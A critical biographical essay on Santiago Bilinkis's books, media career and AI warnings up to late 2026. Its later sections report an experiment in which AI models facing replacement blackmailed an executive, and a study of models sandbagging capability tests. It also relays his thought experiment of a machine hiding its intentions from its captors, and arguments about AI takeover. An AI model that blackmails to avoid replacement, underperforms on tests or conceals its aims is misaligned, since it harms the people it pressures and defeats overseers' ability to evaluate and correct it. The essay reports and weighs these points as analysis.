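Bilinkis argues that social networks brought back small-town scrutiny, which people had partly escaped by moving to big cities. The networks extended it to the whole of society and added likes, a public count of approval. Because people mostly post their best moments, each user concludes that everyone else is having a better time. Bilinkis adds that these pictures make people less satisfied with their own lives even when they know the pictures are unrealistic.

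This is hard to reconcile with his stated aim of curing readers of their naivety. If knowing doesn't help with the pictures, it may not help much with the rest. He did not want anyone to give up phones, and hoped that people would use them for shared experiences. Speaking at Universidad ORT Uruguay three years later, he gave more practical advice. According to the university's *The limits that used to come from outside* (2022), he recommended turning off notifications, which exist to interrupt, and using tools that track the time spent on each app. He compared this to watching one's diet. A magazine used to end after 64 pages, but now there is always another episode, so people have to set their own limits.

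An obvious objection is that, by his own account, some of the cleverest people in the world were working full time to defeat that kind of self-control. He partly conceded this a year later in a 2023 podcast interview, Multiverses' *Santiago Bilinkis — Artificial Intelligence*. He said that people who overeat know three slices of chocolate cake are bad for them, and that his own discipline came and went. He wanted schools to teach children what TikTok was trying to do to them, and said society was not dealing properly with a business model built on human weakness. He did not say what laws, if any, he would like to see.

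### *Artificial*

Bilinkis wrote his third book with the Argentine neuroscientist Mariano Sigman, and it came out in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Bilinkis is an economist by training and half the book's subject was the human mind, so working with a neuroscientist made sense. The publisher describes the book as a conversation between the two men about the origins, uses and risks of AI, and insists that it is not a book of predictions.

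The book's central image, which came from Sigman, a keen cyclist, compares using AI to travelling by car or bicycle. A person on foot is slow and soon tires. A car goes much further and faster without physical effort, but driving everywhere harms people's health. A bicycle extends the rider's range while the rider still does the work. Having AI write a whole essay is like driving, while using it to attempt a harder essay is like cycling. The danger, in the book's terms, is that people become "cognitively sedentary".

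A second thought experiment is about the skills people lose. An adult brought from 10,000 years ago to Buenos Aires would struggle, but a baby from the same period, raised there, would be indistinguishable from other children. The adult therefore lacks culture, not intelligence. Bilinkis reckoned that he and his contemporaries, sent back to that world, would last a week, or perhaps one night in winter, because they rely on matches and supermarkets for what their ancestors knew how to do themselves. Some skills, such as lighting fires with sticks, can be lost without harm, but he did not think this was true of writing and critical thought.

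That November he made the same case more bluntly to La Nación's business audience. He said people lose abilities whenever they delegate something to a technology, so by delegating mental tasks they risk losing the ability to think. It is a big step from losing particular abilities to losing the ability to think. Mathematics survived even though calculators replaced a lot of mental arithmetic, and he offered no measurements of how AI use affects people.

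None of the three books seems to have drawn much published criticism, and press coverage consists largely of interviews. The podcast's host did challenge Bilinkis, arguing that writing had also relieved people of the burden of memory, and that this had led to longer and more complex works than an oral culture could produce. AI might likewise free people to reason about harder things. Bilinkis agreed that this was possible but thought the car more likely to win, noting that he could see plenty of cars and no bicycles from his window in Buenos Aires.

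His next answer was better. He said the host was thinking of people like the two of them, whereas most Argentine children were poor, and poor children got a very basic education that left them with fewer skills to fall back on. He weakened the point a little by claiming that some of them managed with 200 words, about as many as a two-year-old can say. The host replied that these children probably knew many more words, only different ones.

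Explaining technology quickly and simply can lead to errors. La Nación quotes Bilinkis as saying that AI made no advances for more than 70 years after the Second World War, until machines began to learn around 2015. But a program had learned to play draughts in the 1950s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Bilinkis was clearer and more accurate elsewhere in the talk, when he compared machine learning with how people learn. He likened training a system on millions of X-rays to study, and TikTok's method to trial and error, because it shows a new user all sorts of videos until it identifies what that person likes.

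*Artificial* also considers machines that might become conscious. Bilinkis argued that if you woke up in a prison with no idea why, it would be sensible to pretend to be asleep, count the guards and speak only when you had a plan. A conscious computer that saw people as a threat might do the same. He therefore thought the first encounters would matter a great deal, and that saying "please" to ChatGPT was perhaps not so silly.

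The host objected that a very intelligent machine might have no wishes, like a calculator that could answer anything. Bilinkis thought such a machine would be more dangerous, because there would be nobody in it to reason with. He hoped, while admitting he might be naive, that a conscious machine might feel some attachment to its makers, as former colonies do to their mother countries. As evidence, he said that the Spanish airline Iberia flies to Argentina but not to Brazil. Iberia does fly to Brazil, however, and Argentina fought a war for its independence from Spain.

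By 2023 Bilinkis was much warier of giving dates. In an undated El Cronista article, he told people to become "centaurs", because a human with a computer beats a computer alone. The article is probably older, since its headline is about robots taking jobs. In La Nación's *En vez de repartir el dinero se podrá distribuir el trabajo*, also undated, he said that jobs as people knew them would be gone within ten years. When Multiverses asked him in 2023 which careers were safe, he said that he had been "very, very wrong very, very recently" and was afraid to answer. He thought that computers would eventually be able to do anything.

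He suggested that more data and computing power alone would not produce another leap like ChatGPT, but that giving AI a body might. Models have since improved greatly without bodies, though new training methods have helped as well as scale.

He feared killer robots less than machines that could make people fall in love with them, because a person in love will do almost anything. TikTok had worked out what entertains each user from a few days of data, and he saw no reason why working out what makes someone fall in love should be much harder. At the end of the same conversation, he described a company he had recently invested in, which was trying to build AI versions of individual people so their families could keep talking to them after they died.

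## Current media work and public warnings about AI

On his website, Bilinkis describes himself as a communicator first, then a writer, then an entrepreneur. His main project is *Futuro en Construcción* ("Future under Construction"), a series of YouTube video essays about technology, science and the mistakes people make when they think. He also posts short clips from it on Instagram and TikTok. In mid-2025 he released two episodes of about twenty minutes each, two weeks apart, one on using AI and one on its dangers.

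### Radio, podcast and print

He had been doing something similar on the radio since 2012, in a column he shared with Gerry Garbulsky, the director of TEDxRíodelaPlata. It was part of *Basta de Todo*, Matías Martin's afternoon programme on the Buenos Aires station Metro 95.1. At first they relied heavily on TED. In *Arte transformador* (Bilinkis and Garbulsky, 2012), they recommended talks about a virtual choir of 2,000 voices and an artist who wanted to turn the world inside out. In *Repensando la educación* (Bilinkis and Garbulsky, 2013), they spent 40 minutes on how schools might teach differently and reminded listeners that the programme had been giving away tickets to that week's TEDx event.

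Bilinkis returned to the subject of schools ten years later, when ChatGPT was causing them trouble. For *¿Qué vale la pena aprender?* (Bilinkis, 2023), he surveyed students, teachers and parents to find out what schools should drop to make room for new subjects, and how they could examine pupils who could get answers from a chatbot.

By then Martin had ended *Basta de Todo*, 19 years after its first broadcast in December 2001, blaming a poor relationship with the station's management, according to El Marplatense's *Matías Martin anunció el final de su programa de radio*. He took his afternoon show to another station, Urbana Play, and called it *Todo Pasa*, as La Nación's *Este 2021 fue un gran año después de muchos difíciles* (2021) reported.

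*(Des)conectados* (Bilinkis, 2018) was part of the column's seventh season, and the twelfth began in March 2023, so the column evidently continued without missing a year. It probably moved to *Todo Pasa*, but no independent source confirms which station carried it after Metro.

The podcast began as recordings of these columns, and its feed now also carries the audio of *Futuro en Construcción*. A podcast directory lists 301 episodes of *La columna de Santiago Bilinkis* since 2012, with an average rating of 4.9 from about 1,500 reviews.

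Sources disagree about which outlet Bilinkis writes a column for. He calls himself a La Nación columnist, while another online biography places him at Infobae, a news site. Both outlets often publish articles about him by other people, so finding his name in one doesn't show that he writes for it. La Nación is the better guess because he names it himself.

### Free videos and paid talks

Bilinkis gives most of this work away. He sells no courses or memberships on his site and offers his first two books there as free downloads. His newsletter has more than 100,000 subscribers, by his own count. HiCue Speakers claims that he reaches tens of millions of people every month on video and audio platforms. That figure is more plausible as a count of views, which would include repeat views by the same person.

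The credits for one 2025 video episode name six people besides Bilinkis, plus two outside firms, for research, editing, design, music and the short clips. The money for this work presumably comes from companies, since Bilinkis gives about 60 corporate talks a year and four agencies represent him.

An older fact sheet from HiCue Speakers listed his fee as $10,000 to $20,000 a talk, though clients must now inquire about the fee on the agency's main site. At those prices, 60 talks a year would bring in $600,000 to $1.2 million before commissions. He may well earn less, because the agency calls its ranges a guideline and local clients may pay a different rate. The podcast directory also lists sponsors for his show, but the same entry gives the show's location as Saudi Arabia.

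Bilinkis's free videos advertise his talks, which probably fund the videos. He wrote a book against companies that live off people's attention, and this arrangement suits him because he can earn his fee without keeping viewers watching for as long as possible. He still depends on those companies, because he finds his audience on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, and his reach there is one of the agency's main selling points.

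The paid talks also seem more cheerful than the free warnings. HiCue's description of his AI talk compares the technology to a new player on the team whom people must learn to work with, and it mentions ethical challenges in a single sentence. In another talk, he tells managers that the formula behind a company's success can ruin it when conditions change. The difference is understandable, because firms that book a speaker on AI mostly want to know what to do with it, but someone who heard only the corporate talks could miss how worried he is.

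The agency HiCue lists four honours for this work. It says Bilinkis won the Spanish Ídolo award for 2024 in science, culture and technology, and was nominated as a digital creator for a Martín Fierro, Argentina's best-known broadcasting prize. It also says the city of Buenos Aires named him a distinguished personality in science and technology, and the Argentine Senate gave him its Sarmiento Award. No independent source confirms any of the four.

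### From chatbots to agents

At the start of 2026 Bilinkis was still talking mainly about social networks. *Santiago Bilinkis con Pedro Rosemblat* (Bilinkis, 2026), the podcast version of an interview for the streaming channel Gelatina, came out on 21 January. In it he argued that the networks had stopped being social, because almost everything people see there now comes from algorithms and very little from friends. This was close to the argument of his 2019 book, but he gave more weight to politics and to the platforms' power to change opinions without users noticing. He also discussed how much ChatGPT flatters its users, and transhumanism, the idea of using technology to take human bodies and minds beyond their natural limits.

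By July his attention had moved to what AI could do by itself. On 25 July the Mendoza news site MDZ published *La inteligencia artificial será una de las principales palancas de presión*, an interview with him by Martínez. Asked about predictions that AI would match or overtake human intelligence around 2030, Bilinkis first said that a powerful tool had been free or nearly free for almost four years, yet 80% of people used it in a very basic way or not at all. Many, he said, had only replaced Google searches with questions to a chatbot.

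A year earlier, in *Cómo usar IA para mejorar tu vida personal y laboral*, Bilinkis (2025) had said that 70% of people weren't using AI well. Both figures are best read as his way of saying "most people", not as evidence that people were getting worse at using AI, since "not well" and "very basic" are loose categories that probably overlap.

His other point in July was about agentic AI. *De la IA generativa a la IA agéntica* (Lagos, 2026), a short article by a lecturer at the University of Chile, defines this as systems that can generate answers and also plan, make limited decisions, use tools and carry out whole tasks within a controlled environment. For example, a chatbot can draft a polite payment reminder for a shopkeeper, while an agentic system with access to the accounts could find the unpaid invoices, write to each customer and record who had paid.

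Bilinkis said that the jump from chatbots to agentic AI came at the beginning of 2026 and that most people had not noticed it. His examples were OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and run software. Both had come out in 2025, so he must have meant when they became good enough to matter.

He also predicted that AI would become one of the main ways countries put pressure on each other in disputes. That should concern Argentina, where people and companies rely largely on models built in the United States and China and could lose access to them during a dispute.

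### The warnings of late 2026

The headlines became much darker from September. Gallardo's *¿Cómo la IA podría matarnos a todos?* covered Bilinkis's appearance on Luzu, a popular Argentine streaming channel, where he explained what the article called the most dangerous side of AI. The article is undated, but the news site Urgente24 had published it by the end of that month. The headline, which asks how AI could kill everyone, may be the editors' wording and not Bilinkis's.

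On 22 October the business site iProfesional published an interview with Bilinkis from a series called *Malditos Optimistas* ("Damned Optimists"). In *Es el mayor cambio tecnológico de la historia* (Fleiderman, 2026), he called AI the most important technological change in history and said it was speeding up change so much that companies found it hard to plan. By that evening the site had changed the headline to *El mayor desafío para emprender e innovar es bancarse el riesgo*, his remark that the hardest part of starting a business or innovating is putting up with the risk.

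He advised innovators to start from a problem, design a solution, test a prototype and accept failure as part of the process. Officenet's long business plan had not accounted for the trouble with unpaid cheques, so he had good reason to recommend testing early.

Eight days later, the Colombian site Pulzo reported a more personal remark. In *No quisiera estar en el lugar de nuestros hijos* (Aponte, 2026), Bilinkis said he would not like to be in our children's place and could not imagine what the world would be like in two years. His uncertainty is easier to defend than the dated forecasts he made around 2015, but it gives young people very little to act on.

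### Who would set the rules

On 27 November, Infobae reported Bilinkis's appearance on *La Fórmula Podcast*. In *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*, Hadad (2026) quotes him as saying that if people create a species or creature more intelligent than themselves, "it is ridiculous to think that we are going to set the rules". He also said that society still had time to debate limits on AI and that regulation was urgent.

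These statements are consistent if the order of events matters. AI may come to exceed human intellectual abilities, and the more intelligent party would then decide how both live, as people do for most other animals. The word "species" seems to invite this comparison. People could not count on governing such a machine once it existed, but before then they can still govern the companies and governments trying to build it.

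The weak step in Bilinkis's argument is the one from intelligence to power. Less intelligent people often give orders to cleverer ones, who mostly obey because they depend on the same laws, salaries and neighbours as everybody else. A machine might not depend on people in this way, especially if it could outthink whole institutions. But Bilinkis needs a reason like this, because intelligence alone doesn't put anyone in charge.

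A machine also differs from a new species in that people train it. If they could give it the aims they intended, it might follow human rules willingly, however intelligent it was. This is probably the most important point in dispute. Bilinkis (2025) had already looked at some of the evidence on it in *Los Verdaderos Peligros De La IA (y Cómo Te Afectan)*, an episode published on 2 July 2025, in which he asks whether machines that think also deceive.

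One source he lists for this is an Anthropic experiment that gave AI models control of the email at a fictional company. When the models learned that the company planned to replace them, many tried to blackmail the executive responsible. He also lists a paper on "sandbagging", which showed that language models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on other tests.

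Researchers set up both situations deliberately, and in the sandbagging study they prompted or trained the models to underperform. The results show that nobody should assume a model will keep to its developers' aims or that a test will reveal everything it can do, but they don't show that an AI will seize control in ordinary use. They support his call for early limits more than his certainty about who would win.

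At the end of the episode, Bilinkis drew on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the kind of AI now in use, who have both warned that it could lead to catastrophe. Hinton often points out that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. Bilinkis's remark about the rules is essentially the same argument.

### Disinformation, cyberattacks and jobs

The other dangers he raised on *La Fórmula* do not require AI to be smarter than people. He said AI could multiply disinformation, deepen social manipulation and make cyberattacks easier. The 2025 episode best illustrates what he meant by the first two. It cites a fake video of Mexican president Claudia Sheinbaum and an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written arguments on Reddit, without telling its users, to see whether they changed people's minds.

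The same episode deals with people who become attached to chatbots. Bilinkis cites research on companion apps and OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered users too much. He also cites the extreme cases of a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow and another who took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot. These cases show that a chatbot can encourage someone who is already in trouble, but two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

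His concern about cyberattacks follows from agentic AI. Breaking into a computer system takes many steps, from finding a flaw to hiding the evidence, and a program that can carry out long office tasks can in principle carry out these too. Attackers therefore need less skill. Defenders can use the same programs to find their own flaws first, so it isn't clear which side gains more.

Bilinkis told Hadad's listeners that agentic AI was already transforming work and that every profession faced changes, and he urged people to learn to use the tools. But if most people and companies barely use AI, as he said in July, many jobs will change more slowly than the technology does. He also said he couldn't picture the world in two years, so he can hardly know which tools will be worth knowing then. His advice is still sensible for the next few months, and given his earlier worry about people losing the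 ability to think, he presumably wants them to learn the tools without relying on them for everything.

### Hopes for a longer life

Bilinkis still has some of his old optimism when it comes to biology. In the iProfesional interview, he discussed advances in biotechnology and longevity and said his bet was to extend the years of youth while medicine gained time. The idea is that people who stay healthy for another decade will be alive for the treatments discovered in that time, which may keep them alive until the next ones.

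Aubrey de Grey and Ray Kurzweil, whose ideas Bilinkis has followed since his blogging days, have both argued for this strategy. It is more modest than the thousand-year life mentioned on the back cover of Bilinkis's first book. To live that long, people would need medicine to add more than a year of life for every year that passed, and it has never come close to doing so for adults. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but researchers still have to wait for people to age to learn whether a drug slows ageing.

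The modest version doesn't depend on any of this, because someone who gains ten good years by looking after their health still benefits if the miracle treatment never arrives.

### Two Argentine sceptics

Other Argentine commentators were less alarmed that autumn, although the two cited here weren't responding to Bilinkis. Muro (2026), in *¿Todos vamos a morir en manos de la IA?*, a column of 17 September for the news site Cenital, argued that every warning about AI companies destroying humanity also advertises how capable their products are. This is a fair reason to be suspicious when the companies issue the warnings, though a warning that helps their business can still be true. The argument applies less directly to Bilinkis, who doesn't sell AI models, though he does sell talks about AI and has a reported link to the investment firm Starlight Ventures.

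Alexander Ditzend, the founder and president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, disputed the idea that AI threatens humanity. La Nación published Menghini's (2026) interview with him on 19 October under the title *No hay evidencia* ("There is no evidence"). Ditzend said that AI had gigantic potential to change people's lives and that those who introduced it should be aware of what they were doing.

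Ditzend is right if he means that no AI has yet come close to threatening humanity, but saying there is no evidence at all would go too far. Experiments like the ones Bilinkis cited are relevant, though they fall well short of settling the question. Bilinkis could also reasonably object to waiting for stronger proof, because if he is right about who would set the rules, it could arrive too late for anyone to act on it.
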